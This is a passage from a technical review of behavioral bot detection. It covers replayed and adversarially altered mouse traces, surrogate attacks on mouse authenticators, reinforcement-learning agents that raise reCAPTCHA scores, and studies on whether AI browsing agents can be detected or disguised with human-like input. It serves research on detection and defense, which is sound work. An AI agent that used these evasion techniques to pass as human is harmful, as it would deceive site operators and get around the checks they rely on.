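Both studies attacked systems that verify a particular user, so their success rates, like those for forged typing, do not directly apply to bot detection. A behavioral classifier trained on sessions assembled from pieces of recorded input could learn to recognize where the pieces join, but an attacker who only needs to pass as human can use pieces from anyone's recordings.

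Solano and colleagues found composed replays harder to defend against than adversarial examples, but not impossible. Khan and colleagues report that adding attack samples to the classifier's training data worked well. The classifier may have learned patterns specific to one method of composition, much as detectors in the cursor tests learned the flaws of particular generators, so a different way of joining the pieces could require new training.

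### What it costs to look for copies

Recorded sessions take little storage space. A session of a thousand points, each with two coordinates and a time, takes about 12 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number, so a million sessions take about 12 gigabytes. If a site compresses each session to 64 numbers, as ReBotDetector does, a million take about 256 megabytes, and the site can search them much faster than it can run DTW on the full paths. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, since detailed records of how people move can help to identify them.

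False matches are harder to control. In the test with altered replays, no two sessions reached the detector's threshold, so it produced no false matches. The 1,469 sessions form about 1.1 million pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no match among them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 per million pairs. At that rate, an honest visitor would match almost three of a million stored sessions on average. The real rate for perfect matches is probably far lower, but a site would need a looser threshold to catch altered replays, and that raises the rate. Comparing a session only with others from the same account or the same day leaves fewer chances for error but misses copies outside that group.

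A stored history of past sessions limits the reuse of recordings, but a site cannot use it to detect a recording's first use unless the site also saw the original session. If an attacker has to supply a fresh one-minute recording for every visit, 10,000 visits require about 167 hours of human activity. That is a serious obstacle to comment spam, though perhaps not to theft from bank accounts. An attacker can avoid this labor by secretly recording other people's sessions. Using each recording only once per site also hides the reuse, unless the sites compare their data.

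Page randomization is a form of moving-target defense, which keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. When the page varies between visits, returning visitors have to take different paths, while a simple replay follows the old one. Sadeghpour tested this defense against the altered replays as well and described it as particularly challenging for attackers to overcome.

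Varying the page layout also makes comparison with stored sessions more useful. Suppose that on a fixed page, a person's repeat visits have DTW distances of 60 or more, and altered replays have distances of 40 to 80 from their originals. No threshold separates the two groups. If varying the layout raises the human distances above 200 but doesn't change the replay distances, a threshold of 100 flags every replay without flagging any human visits.

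An attacker can respond with a program that reads the new layout and adjusts the recording to match. This takes more work than playing the recording back unchanged, and it brings back the distorted timing and the joins, which a movement classifier can look for. Moving a familiar button also slows down regular users and may cause particular trouble for people who depend on assistive software. A site therefore has reason to keep the changes small, but smaller changes make it harder to tell a person's repeat visits from a replay.

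## Adversarial examples and attacks that learn from a detector's score

Generated input and replay are both meant to resemble human behavior. An attacker who targets one classifier only needs to find a trace that it misclassifies as human, even if the trace doesn't resemble human behavior.

A classifier flags a perfect imitation of human movement exactly as often as it flags people, but an adversarial example can pass more often than a real person. Suppose a classifier measures only efficiency and flags every movement above 0.94. In Chu and colleagues' blog data, 29% of human movements exceeded that value, so the classifier would also flag 29% of the movements from a generator that imitated those people perfectly. A cursor that zigzags to the button along 45-degree diagonals has an efficiency of 0.71, so it always passes, even though people don't move a cursor that way.

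### The optimization problem

Someone who builds an imitation looks for a generator whose distribution Q is as close as possible to the human distribution P. No classifier appears in that problem. For an adversarial example, the attacker starts from a trace x and tries to

minimize c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < τ and x′ ∈ V

Here c measures the size of the change, f is the classifier's bot score, τ is its threshold, and V is the set of traces that still complete the task, such as reaching the button.

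If the classifier is a neural network and the attacker has a copy of it, calculus gives an approximate answer quickly. The fast gradient sign method, which researchers developed for images, changes every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇f(x))

A trace of 100 points has 200 coordinates. If moving any one of them by a pixel changes the score by 0.004, moving all 200 in the right directions changes it by about 0.8, enough to change a confident "bot" classification to a confident "human" one. These changes are fitted to the decision boundary that one model learned, so a model that uses other features may still flag the trace.

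An attacker needs no such calculation against a crude classifier, because it accepts such a wide range of input as human. In *Generating Human-like Motion to Defeat Interaction-Based CAPTCHAs*, Moore and Walcott trained one neural network to produce paths and another to produce the time of each point. Neither network received any information about the classifier. The classifier measured only average speed and how far a path exceeded the straight-line distance, and it accepted the generated paths almost as often as human ones. Yet when plotted, the generated paths looked quite different from the human paths. They were longer and more uniform, and many were close to parabolas. They were also more tightly clustered than human paths on the two measured features, but a classifier that judges one path at a time cannot use that difference.

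### Why input events are harder to alter than images

Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, where the attacker can change each pixel independently and any combination of pixel values is still an image. Input events must stay in time order, so an attacker can't always change their timestamps independently. If a trace has events at 0, 8 and 16 milliseconds, changing each timestamp by up to 5 milliseconds can put the second event before the first, which no browser would report.

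The cursor must also reach its target. Suppose an attack adds 50 pixels per second, in the same direction, to every velocity in a one-second movement. That is a small change for a cursor traveling at 600 pixels per second, but the cursor ends 50 pixels from its target and misses a button 20 pixels wide. An attacker can require the changes to cancel out over the movement, but this leaves fewer changes to choose from.

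Many classifiers compute features from recorded events, so the attacker controls the features only indirectly. Some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible trace. A path of 540 pixels that takes 0.9 seconds has an average speed of 600 pixels per second. To lower the speed to 400, an attacker has to change the length or the duration too, which may move one of those features in the wrong direction. Some classifiers also lack useful gradients. A decision tree's score changes only when a feature crosses a split, so a small change to the trace usually leaves the score the same and doesn't show the attacker which direction to try.

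The computer rounds cursor positions to whole pixels, and the browser reports only some of them. A change of half a pixel, or one that falls between two reports, may disappear before the classifier receives the trace.

Input events are easier to alter than images in one respect. An adversarial image usually has to look unchanged to a person, so the alterations must be small. Nobody watches a visitor's cursor, so alterations to its movement can be large. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* that people could not judge a mouse trace by eye anyway.

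### Attacks on a mouse-movement authenticator

Tan and colleagues studied systems that check whether the person moving the mouse is the account holder. They assumed that the attacker has broken into the victim's computer and can record the victim's mouse activity, while the authenticator runs on a remote server. The attacker never receives the authenticator's scores or verdicts and has none of its training data.

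The researchers attacked an SVM authenticator that used 64 calculated features and a convolutional neural network (CNN) authenticator, which detects local patterns in a sequence, in this case of velocities. The mouse data came from two public collections, Balabit, with 10 users, and TWOS, with usable data from 23. TWOS had more recording errors, and the authenticators did worse on it by most measures. The researchers compared three kinds of attack.

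The statistics-based attack measured how often the victim's cursor moved in steps of each size and direction, then generated random steps with the same frequencies. It spaced the events evenly at the victim's median interval.

**The imitation-based attack** used a recurrent neural network trained on the victim's recordings to predict the next cursor position from the previous ones. The network then generated new sequences by using its own predictions as input.

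In **the surrogate-based attack**, the researchers trained a surrogate classifier to distinguish the victim's movements from those in the other collection. They then applied the fast gradient sign method a fixed number of times to each of several arbitrary movements, to make the surrogate more likely to accept it as the victim's. In a further test, they gave the surrogate the same design as the real authenticator and training data from the same group of users.

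The table shows the share of sequences that each authenticator accepted as the victim's. The last row shows this share for the victim's real movements, calculated from the alert rates that Tan and colleagues report.

| Sequences submitted | Balabit, SVM | Balabit, CNN | TWOS, SVM | TWOS, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics-based | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation-based | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
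| Surrogate of a different design | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Surrogate of the same design | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| The victim's own movements | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |

In three of the four cases, the authenticator accepted sequences from a surrogate of the same design more often than it accepted the real user. Tan and colleagues explain that imitation cannot do this, because even a generator that reproduced the victim's movements perfectly would be accepted only as often as the victim. On Balabit, the best imitations came close to that rate.

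The surrogate attack depended heavily on how well the attacker guessed the authenticator's design. The altered sequences fooled their own surrogate 85% to 100% of the time, so most of the failures came when the attacker used them on the real system. In the same test, with the same data, sequences built against an SVM fooled the CNN only 40% of the time on Balabit and 22% on TWOS, so better training data does not explain the gain from a matching design. An attacker who guesses the wrong design may do no better than one who uses simple statistics.

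Tan and colleagues conclude that the neural attacks consistently outperformed the statistics-based one, but their SVM results don't support this. On Balabit, the statistics-based attack beat every version of the imitation, and on TWOS it beat both surrogates of a different design.

The success rates also need to be compared with how often these authenticators accept ordinary movements by other people. Their equal error rates were 13% to 29%, so at the corresponding threshold the weakest would accept 29% of such movements. An attack that succeeds 26% of the time against it does no better than that. The same researchers cite a stronger authenticator, with an equal error rate of 10% to 13%, but did not attack it because it takes pictures of paths as input.

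These authenticators, like the typing authenticators in the earlier tests, learned only to tell people apart, so the results do not measure bot detection. The researchers also removed clicks from the data, so the altered sequences did not have to reach a target. The pattern of transfer still applies to bot detectors, because any attack through a surrogate is built against one model and has to work on another.

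### Learning from a score

An attacker who receives scores can do without a copy of the classifier. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a reward and gradually makes well-rewarded actions more likely. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, a standard method called REINFORCE changes the agent in the direction

∇E[R] = E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ]

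where Rₜ is the reward that follows step t. The formula involves only the agent's own probabilities and the rewards, so the detector can be a decision tree or a service on someone else's server. The price is a large number of attempts, because a single reward contains little information about which of the many actions earned it.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, provides such a score. It runs in the background without showing users a puzzle and gives the website a number from 0 (likely a bot) to 1 (likely a human). The website's operator decides how to use the score.

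Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019), in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, treated the page as a grid. A reinforcement learning agent started near one of the top corners and moved the cursor up, down, left or right until it reached a button. They counted a run as a success if reCAPTCHA returned a score of 0.9. Over 1,000 runs, the agent succeeded 97.4% of the time on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. For a full screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, they had the agent cross a chain of small grids without retraining it, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time.

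This agent probably did not learn from Google's score. Akrout and colleagues describe the score as the reward for an interaction, but they also write that they trained the agent on a grid and then applied what it had learned to the real service. In Moore and Walcott's reading, the agent earned rewards for getting closer to the target and never tried to replicate human movement. If they are right, the agent learned to find a button, and the high scores came afterward. The published design allows movement in only four directions and does not model human speed.

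One result indicated that cursor movement mattered. The success rate fell when the cursor jumped farther at each step, in one case to below 80%. The researchers suggested that the service treated large jumps as nonhuman.

The paper also describes the agent clicking a reCAPTCHA checkbox, which version 3 does not have. Moore and Walcott thought the test used version 2, though the numerical score suggests version 3. Either way, the paper does not make clear which interaction the service was evaluating.

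### A test on three websites

Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Captcha me if you can* (2022). Stanislowski's 2025 student review, *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, describes three agents of increasing ability. One moved the cursor along straight segments, another used curves and varied its delays, and the most capable could also type and scroll.

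The researchers trained and tested these agents on three websites in turn. They ran the first site themselves. The second had hundreds of real requests a day, and its owners shared the scores. The third had thousands of requests a day and already used reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers learned only whether this third site blocked a request, so they used it only to test the most capable agent.

This agent had little feedback to learn from, because the service returned only four values (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9), probably with deliberate random variation. The agent also could not see which of its actions the service had measured. Its average score on the second site still rose from about 0.45 to about 0.65 during training. The score of an agent that had stopped learning fell over the same period, which Stanislowski attributes to that agent's repetitive input.

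On the third site, the researchers grouped sessions by how trustworthy the browser appeared before the agent acted. They compared the agent with a simple bot that did not learn.

| Initial impression of the browser | Simple bot got through | Learning agent got through |
|---|---|---|
| Likely human | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| Likely bot | 20.8% | 70.1% |

In initially distrusted browsers, the learning agent's success rate was about 49 percentage points higher than the simple bot's, which is good evidence that behavior affected the outcome. But the simple bot in a trusted browser got through more often than the learning agent in a distrusted one. Using a trusted browser instead of a distrusted one raised the simple bot's success rate by about 64 points.

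It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from a wider range of actions, because the learning agent could type and scroll, while the simple bot behaved like a typical bot. A fair test of the training would compare the trained agent with an untrained one that could perform the same actions.

### What a live score proves

A live service's score applies to the whole session, so researchers have to change only the mouse movement to learn whether it was responsible for a high score. The most useful controls would be a session with no movement, one with a straight line and one with a person using the mouse, all in the same browser, on the same network and with the same history.

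Akrout and colleagues reported no such comparison for their successful runs, but some of their other observations show why it matters. When the browser ran under automation software, the service always returned a low score, even if a person was controlling the mouse. Sessions that came through Tor, a network that hides the visitor's address, received 0.3. Browsers logged in to a Google account scored higher than those that were not. If an ordinary browser with a clean address would have scored 0.9 after almost any movement, the 97.4% figure largely measures the effect of the browser.

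The four results from the third website fit that interpretation. Stanislowski also cites earlier research reporting that movement and typing influenced reCAPTCHA v2 less once the service had rated the browser favorably. For the same reason, Moore and Walcott could not have isolated the effect of movement on a live service, so they built their own classifier.

A thousand runs from one computer are weaker evidence than runs from a thousand separate visitors, because they share a browser, a network address and a history. More runs reduce random error but cannot correct for something unusual about that setup. The choice of page may also matter, because reCAPTCHA v3 gathers data on how people normally use a site, and a page that researchers set up for a test has few other visitors to compare with the agent.

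These results date from 2019 and 2022, and reCAPTCHA has changed since. Google uses data from reCAPTCHA to improve it, and Stanislowski notes that this makes it hard to tell how far the 2022 findings still apply. The researchers reported their findings to Google, which closed the report as intended behavior that it would not fix. Stanislowski suggests that Google was relying on the service's ability to adapt. He also cites a 2025 evaluation of Turnstile, Cloudflare's competing service, which returns only pass or fail. According to Stanislowski, Sateur, Martínez Llamas and colleagues showed that a similar approach could work there too. None of these results gives a current evasion rate for either service.

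### Hiding or coarsening the score

A detector can limit what attackers learn from its scores by revealing less. A score with four possible values already gives an attacker less information than a finely graded one, and adding random variation forces the attacker to average over many sessions.

Suppose two versions of a bot have average scores of 0.55 and 0.60, and scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the attacker needs about 565 sessions with each version. If the site reveals only whether the score exceeded 0.5, and scores are roughly normally distributed, the attacker needs about 900, or 60% more. The increase is much larger when both versions score far below the threshold, because then nearly every verdict is a block and the attacker cannot tell which version is closer to passing.

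Frequent or repetitive requests lowered the reCAPTCHA score, and Stanislowski believes this limited what the agents in the 2022 study could learn. A site can make learning even harder by acting late, for example by canceling a suspicious ticket order an hour after accepting it, because the attacker then can't easily connect the outcome with one session's behavior.

A detector's score is harder to keep secret when anyone can install the service. reCAPTCHA v3 sends its score to the website's server and not to the visitor, so a bot on someone else's site never receives it. But the 2022 agent learned on a site where the researchers could read the scores, and it then performed well on a site where they could not.

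Scores are also useful to honest websites. Stanislowski points out that a site that sees the score can set a stricter threshold than the default of 0.5. The simple bot's average score on the second website was above that default. A service that returns only pass or fail sets the threshold for every site.

### Using more than one classifier

An adversarial example built against one model often fails against another, so disagreement between models can reveal it. Tan and colleagues proposed running several authenticators, choosing one at random at each step and comparing how often each raises an alert. An unusual but legitimate session should raise every authenticator's alert rate to some degree, while sequences built against one authenticator should lower its rate and raise the others'.

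On Balabit, the SVM raised alerts on 41% of the real users' sequences and the CNN on 30%. When the researchers submitted sequences built against an SVM surrogate, the SVM's alert rate fell to 8% and the CNN's rose to 66%. They also rotated real movements by 45 to 90 degrees to represent an innocent change in behavior. The alert rates for these were only slightly higher than for the unrotated sequences, at 44% for the SVM and 35% for the CNN.

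The pattern was much weaker on TWOS. The attack raised the SVM's alert rate from 30% to 38% and the CNN's from 48% to 80%, so a rule that looked for an unusually low rate in either model would have missed it, although the gap between the two models grew from 18 points to 43. The proposal also assumes that the attacker uses a single surrogate. An attacker who suspects that a site has two kinds of model can train a surrogate for each and look for sequences that both accept. Such sequences are harder to find, but the study did not measure how much harder.

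### Retraining and adversarial training

A site can also collect the traces that fooled its detector and retrain on them. In *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Iliou and colleagues tested this defense against bots that were retrained too. Their detector used features from a site's web logs, not cursor movement. They trained bots to evade it, retrained the detector on the bots' new behavior, and then trained the bots again. The bots adapted to the retrained detector, and the researchers concluded that the bots could evade detection repeatedly.

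Iliou's doctoral thesis from the same research program, *Machine Learning Based Detection and Evasion Techniques for Advanced Web Bots* (2022), explains that these bots changed their browsing according to whether the detector had caught them. A yes-or-no signal was enough for the bots to learn from, at least in the laboratory. The thesis also covers GANs that generate images of cursor paths to fool an image-recognition detector, and these likewise reduced the detector's performance. Iliou recommends updating detectors continuously, but each update needs labeled examples of the latest bots, and a live site gets no labels for the bots it misses.

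Adversarial training tries to anticipate the attack. The defender chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimize

E_human[L(f_θ(x), human)] + E_bot[max L(f_θ(x′), bot)]

where L is the penalty for a wrong score and the maximum covers every permitted alteration x′ of a bot's trace x. The classifier thus trains on the altered bots that fool it most. The human traces stay as they are, since people do not try to evade detection. The difficulty lies in deciding which alterations to permit. If the set is too narrow, a new kind of attack falls outside it. If it is too wide, it includes traces just like those of real people, and training on them teaches the classifier to flag people.

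The second risk may explain a result in *Designing CAPTCHA Systems with Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Defense* (2026). For every bot session in their training data, the researchers made six altered copies with more human timing, speed and jitter. The idea came from adversarial training, but they altered the sessions by fixed rules instead of searching for the changes that fooled the classifier most. They then trained an XGBoost classifier without any sessions from bots powered by large language models and tested it on those bots. Detection fell from 85.5% to 80.4% when the training data included the altered copies. The researchers suggested that the copies had pushed the classifier's boundary into a region that realistic bots share with people.

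The drop of about 5 points could also be due to chance. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, and the results with altered copies had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The drop is only 1.2 times its standard error. It is safer to conclude that the copies did not help against this unfamiliar kind of bot. They also made little difference on familiar bots, because performance there was already close to perfect.

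### Defenses that act during the session

The main proposal of the 2026 paper is a detector that chooses its actions as the session unfolds. It uses reinforcement learning, as the score-guided attacks do. In a mock ticket shop, the detector receives a visitor's mouse, keyboard, click and scroll events in overlapping windows of 30 events and keeps a running summary. After each window, it can keep observing or place a honeypot, a form field that people cannot see but a program might fill in. At the end of the session, it allows the visitor, blocks them or sets a puzzle at one of three difficulty levels.

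This design gives an attacker less to learn from than a score does, because a honeypot gathers evidence without revealing suspicion and the agent decides only once. The rewards also set explicit penalties of 1.5 points for blocking a person and 1 point for letting a bot through, so the agent learns to be cautious with people. In the final version, it gave nearly all suspected bots a hard puzzle, which a wrongly suspected person could solve to get through.

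The best version reached 97.7% accuracy, detecting 95.4% of the bots and flagging no people. But the original data had only 204 human and 439 bot sessions, and the test set had 31 human sessions. Even if those 31 sessions were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%. When the researchers left one participant's sessions out of training and tested the agent on that person, it let through 98% of sessions for one participant and 96% for another. All participants were from a university and used desktop computers, and none used assistive technology.

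The evidence that the sequence of events matters is modest. An agent given only one random window of each session had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed bots and false alarms) of 94.5%, compared with 96.7% for the same kind of agent given the full session. A conventional XGBoost classifier, run after each session ended, outperformed all the agents, with 99.5% accuracy.

The agents detected 95% of the bots powered by language models, and XGBoost detected 94.4%. The researchers regard these results as the strongest evidence for their approach, but XGBoost's figure comes from 18 sessions, of which it missed one, so the difference isn't meaningful. When such bots were absent from training, the agent caught only 53% of them, far fewer than XGBoost.

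The researchers simulated the puzzles and honeypots in these tests. They assumed, for example, that a bot would pass a hard puzzle 5% of the time and that a bot powered by a language model would fall for a honeypot 5% of the time. Varying most of these assumptions hardly changed accuracy, but when they let bots pass 15% of hard puzzles, accuracy fell to between 91.5% and 93%. The agent relied on hard puzzles for nearly every suspected bot, so its success depended on a task that it did not control and that better software might solve.

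*Designing CAPTCHA Systems with Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Defense* calls its defense adaptive because the agent can update itself after each session, once someone has confirmed whether the visitor was a bot. The researchers warn that wrong labels could reinforce wrong decisions. An attacker could exploit this by having bots behave well until the site confirms some of their sessions as human. The researchers did not test bots that learn from the defender's decisions, leaving them to future work. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to a fixed set of bots and don't show how well the defense would work against bots like Iliou's, which change their behavior each time the detector catches them.

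## Controlled measurements of AI agents, with and without human-like input

An AI browsing agent combines a language model, which selects each action, with automation software, which performs it. The model receives a screenshot of the page, a text version of its structure, or both, and outputs a command, such as a click on the search button. The software then sends the click to the browser, so cursor movements and keystrokes depend mostly on the software. The model affects them mainly through the actions it selects and the time it takes to select them.

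In 2026 several research groups measured input from AI agents on websites and phones they controlled. They knew who or what produced each session. They could also score behavior separately from the browser and network address, which outsiders could not do in the reCAPTCHA tests.

### Seven agents that did not imitate people

Wang and colleagues gave seven AI agents and 56 undergraduates the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary of it. Five of the agents were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus), and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent ran 1,000 trials, and the undergraduates supplied 546 records in total. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, which kept stray crawlers out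 of the data.

The agents did not try to imitate human input. For each click, they produced a single mousemove event at the target, followed immediately by mousedown and mouseup. The cursor in effect jumped from one click to the next, so there was no path whose speed or curvature a classifier could examine. The students, by contrast, produced continuous streams of movement events.

The agents differed more from one another in how they entered text.

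| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Mean flight time (release to next press) | Mean hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Pastes it | – | – |
| Comet | Pastes it, on Windows after a shortcut that selects the field | – | 3.0 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes it with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 ms |
| Claude | Fills the field directly, but can type if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters and fills in the rest directly | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
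| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Students | Type | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |

Manus held each key for about half as long as a student did but left almost no gap before the next one. At those averages, it typed about 18 characters a second, compared with fewer than five for the students. The gaps and hold times of the agents that typed barely varied, with standard deviations of less than a millisecond. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, and its hold times varied more than the students' only because it pressed Ctrl before V and released it afterward. It used this Windows shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

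A website does not always record the timing written into an agent's code. Browser Use's code specifies longer gaps and much shorter hold times than the site measured. Wang and colleagues suggest that the browser queued events while it was drawing the page, then processed them in bursts.

Instructions had little effect on text entry. The prompt for the forum task told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method, and its typing was the fastest.

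The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often brought an element into view instantly and stopped at the same positions across trials, probably because their software located the element through the page's code. Others made several shorter jumps, which would fit a model that processes a new screenshot after each one. The students generally scrolled farther and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures, so a single threshold for scroll distance would not separate people from agents.

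### How far the near-perfect scores apply

Wang and colleagues trained XGBoost on 80% of the records to assign each session to one of eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. With the 50 behavioral features, it reached an F1 score of 0.9994 on the remaining records, which corresponds to about one mistake in 1,500 sessions. With 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts, it reached only 0.82. These features looked identical for Atlas, Browser Use and Claude when they ran on the same Mac. With both sets of features, the classifier made no mistakes.

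In the classifier that used both sets, the most important behavioral feature was whether the visitor pasted text. Pasting helps tell agents apart, but it is a weak sign of automation on an ordinary website, where people paste addresses and passwords.

The scores also fell when the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behavioral features alone, F1 was 0.80 when the forum was the new task, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. The tasks called for different kinds of input, and an agent that fills in a ten-field form produces different totals from one that writes a single long reply. These scores cover all eight classes, so they don't show how often the classifier mistook people for agents. It may mostly have confused one agent with another.

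Adding the browser features raised F1 on a new task to between 0.93 and 0.97. Part of that gain may come from recognizing particular machines, since the local agents ran on a few test computers and the students used their own. Wang and colleagues found no browser fingerprints shared by agents and people, but they warn that the two could well share fingerprints in practice.

The classifier also needed time, because its F1 score kept rising for about three minutes with behavior alone and for about one minute with both sets of features. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so behavioral evidence was most reliable when little of the task was left to block. A site could act sooner if it accepted more errors.

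These results concern seven known agents. The classifier has no class for a new agent, and the researchers did not test whether it would group one with the other agents rather than with people.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI-bot controls in the free plan of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably blocked it because it identified itself, not because of its behavior. They also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but all six other agents completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents.

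This comparison favors the researchers' classifier, which was trained on hundreds of sessions by the same agents on the same site. Cloudflare's controls have to work on any site, and one of the two is a switch for blocking AI crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. The test did not measure Cloudflare's paid bot detection, but it shows that a site relying on the free controls would have let most of these agents in.

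### A second site, designed to expose how agents read a page

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site where different ways of reading a page should lead to different behavior. One button appeared only when the cursor hovered over a panel. A quiz had hidden labels that contradicted the visible answers, and another page delayed its confirmation message by a few seconds. Six agent systems (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) each ran 30 times. Thirty people provided the human baseline.

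Behavior could reliably separate Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, but network evidence, such as encryption settings and page request headers, could not. These three agents pressed roughly 40 to 70 keys per session, in slightly different patterns, and their cursors covered more than 150 pixels on the email form. AutoGen and Skyvern filled in the same form with almost no key presses. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hover.

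A classifier made of many randomized decision trees identified every agent and every person from behavioral features alone. In each round, the researchers trained it on all but one session from each group and tested it on the sessions left out. The test included only 30 people, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Some of the behavioral features also have little to do with movement or typing. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the delayed confirmation in all 30 trials, whereas the human participants had to complete all seven pages. Since the 108 features include which pages a visitor opened, the classifier could recognize these four of the six agents without examining cursor movements. This clue exists only on sites where every honest visitor follows the same route.

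The two studies found different input behavior in some of the same products. ChatGPT's agent pasted text on Wang and colleagues' site but typed it character by character on Kang and colleagues' site. Skyvern typed short entries in the first study but filled them in without keystrokes in the second. The studies used different versions or configurations, so a fingerprint learned in one study might not match the same product in the other. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on new versions or on agents that try to evade it.

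### Detectors that have never seen an agent

Many sites have detectors trained on people and conventional bots, with no examples of AI agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* tests this situation by training four two-class detectors on human and bot data, then running them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Claude's ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in, reading and scrolling.

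| Detector | Agent sessions passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tables of features | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

A two-class detector must assign even unfamiliar input to one of its classes. The two neural networks gave agent sessions an average bot score of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 threshold.

The researchers then trained detectors with a third class for agents. Three kinds of model, each trained on ten random splits of the data, identified every agent session in the test sets. They conclude that the gap is architectural, because a two-class detector cannot represent a third kind of visitor.

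But the new detectors also differed in having agents in their training data. The researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector would also catch agents if its training data labeled them as bots. The lack of agent examples therefore explains the gap better than the lack of a third class, much as typing detectors missed generators that were absent from their training data. A third class is still useful in practice, since a site may want to admit agents that act for its customers while blocking spam bots.

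XGBoost caught every agent without having been trained on any. The researchers call this result brittle because the model relied on coincidental features, such as missing scroll events and clicks with no movement before them. Yet they later say the same missing events make their own detector robust.

### Why a click can reveal automation

When someone moves a mouse, the device reports many small movements to the operating system, which passes them to the browser. The browser then sends them to the page as mousemove events. Turning the wheel produces wheel events in a similar way.

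Automation software can act on a page without producing all the events that a person's hand would. Playwright, which carried out Claude's commands in this study, controls the browser through a programming interface. A command to click a button need not include any pointer movement toward it, and a command to scroll can change the page's position without a wheel event.

These missing events are delivery artifacts, as are clicks of nearly constant length and scroll events at unusually regular intervals. Such artifacts depend on how the software issues each action, and they can differ between tools and even between two commands in the same tool. Wang and colleagues recorded one mousemove event with each click. In the Playwright recordings, the researchers found no movement toward the target before a click.

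The researchers had expected the signal to come from a "pause-think-act" cycle, in which an agent waits for the language model and then performs several actions quickly, and they designed four features around it. Starting with 17 features, they repeatedly removed the least useful one. They removed all four pause-think-act features without any loss in agent detection, along with the entropy and efficiency of the cursor's path, two standard measures of movement.

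Two features, mousemove events per second and variation in click length, were enough to detect every agent. The other features mainly helped separate people from conventional bots. The researchers concluded that their detector recognizes automation software, not the reasoning of a language model.

This conclusion weakens the claim that the detector can tell AI agents from ordinary bots. The researchers simulated their conventional bots instead of recording real scripts that operate a browser through Playwright. Such a script would probably leave the same delivery artifacts as Claude did, so the detector might label it an AI agent.

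A detection rate means little on its own. A detector that used only one of the 17 features, the straightness of the cursor's path, caught 100% of the agents by labeling every visitor an agent. Just a third of those labels were correct, as expected with three groups of equal size.

### Five levels of imitation

The same researchers tested whether more human-like input would hide the agent. They used GAN-generated movements at two of the levels and human recordings at the highest, where they also prepared the agent's actions in advance to avoid pauses while the model generated them.

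| Input | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 1,025 | 100% |
| Curved paths and varied timing from hand-written rules | 150 | 100% |
| Movements from a GAN | 300 | 100% |
| GAN movements with added jitter and human-like timing | 300 | 100% |
| Replayed human movements with human-like timing | 524 | 100% |

The training data contained none of the imitations, so the last four rows test whether a detector trained on unmodified agents also recognizes imitations. If the 524 replay sessions were independent, the true rate of missed sessions would be at most about 0.6%. The first row is less informative, because the researchers had trained the detector on most of those 1,025 sessions. They also report no misses in 22,990 predictions, but that total counts the same 2,299 sessions ten times, once for each random data split.

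Replaying a human cursor path did not help because the program still issued the final click as a separate command, with no movement events leading up to it. Scrolling also still produced no wheel events.

The detector could rely on these missing events, so its 100% detection rate doesn't show that the generated movements were unconvincing. Testing the movements themselves requires removing the delivery artifacts first, as *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* did.

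The researchers also checked whether the detector depended on one obvious flaw, a cursor jump just before a click. They removed the feature that measures this jump and repeated the test with ten random splits. The detector still found every agent because several other features carried the same information.

The researchers attribute detection partly to clicks of almost constant length, but this doesn't fit the design of the test, because three of the imitations drew click lengths from a human-like range and should have varied. The varied lengths may not have reached the recorded events, or the detector may have relied on other features in those sessions, but the published results don't show which.

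### People solving CAPTCHAs as the human baseline

The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, who did not type, scroll or visit several pages. The agent did all three, so a detector could have learned to label any session that included typing as an agent's.

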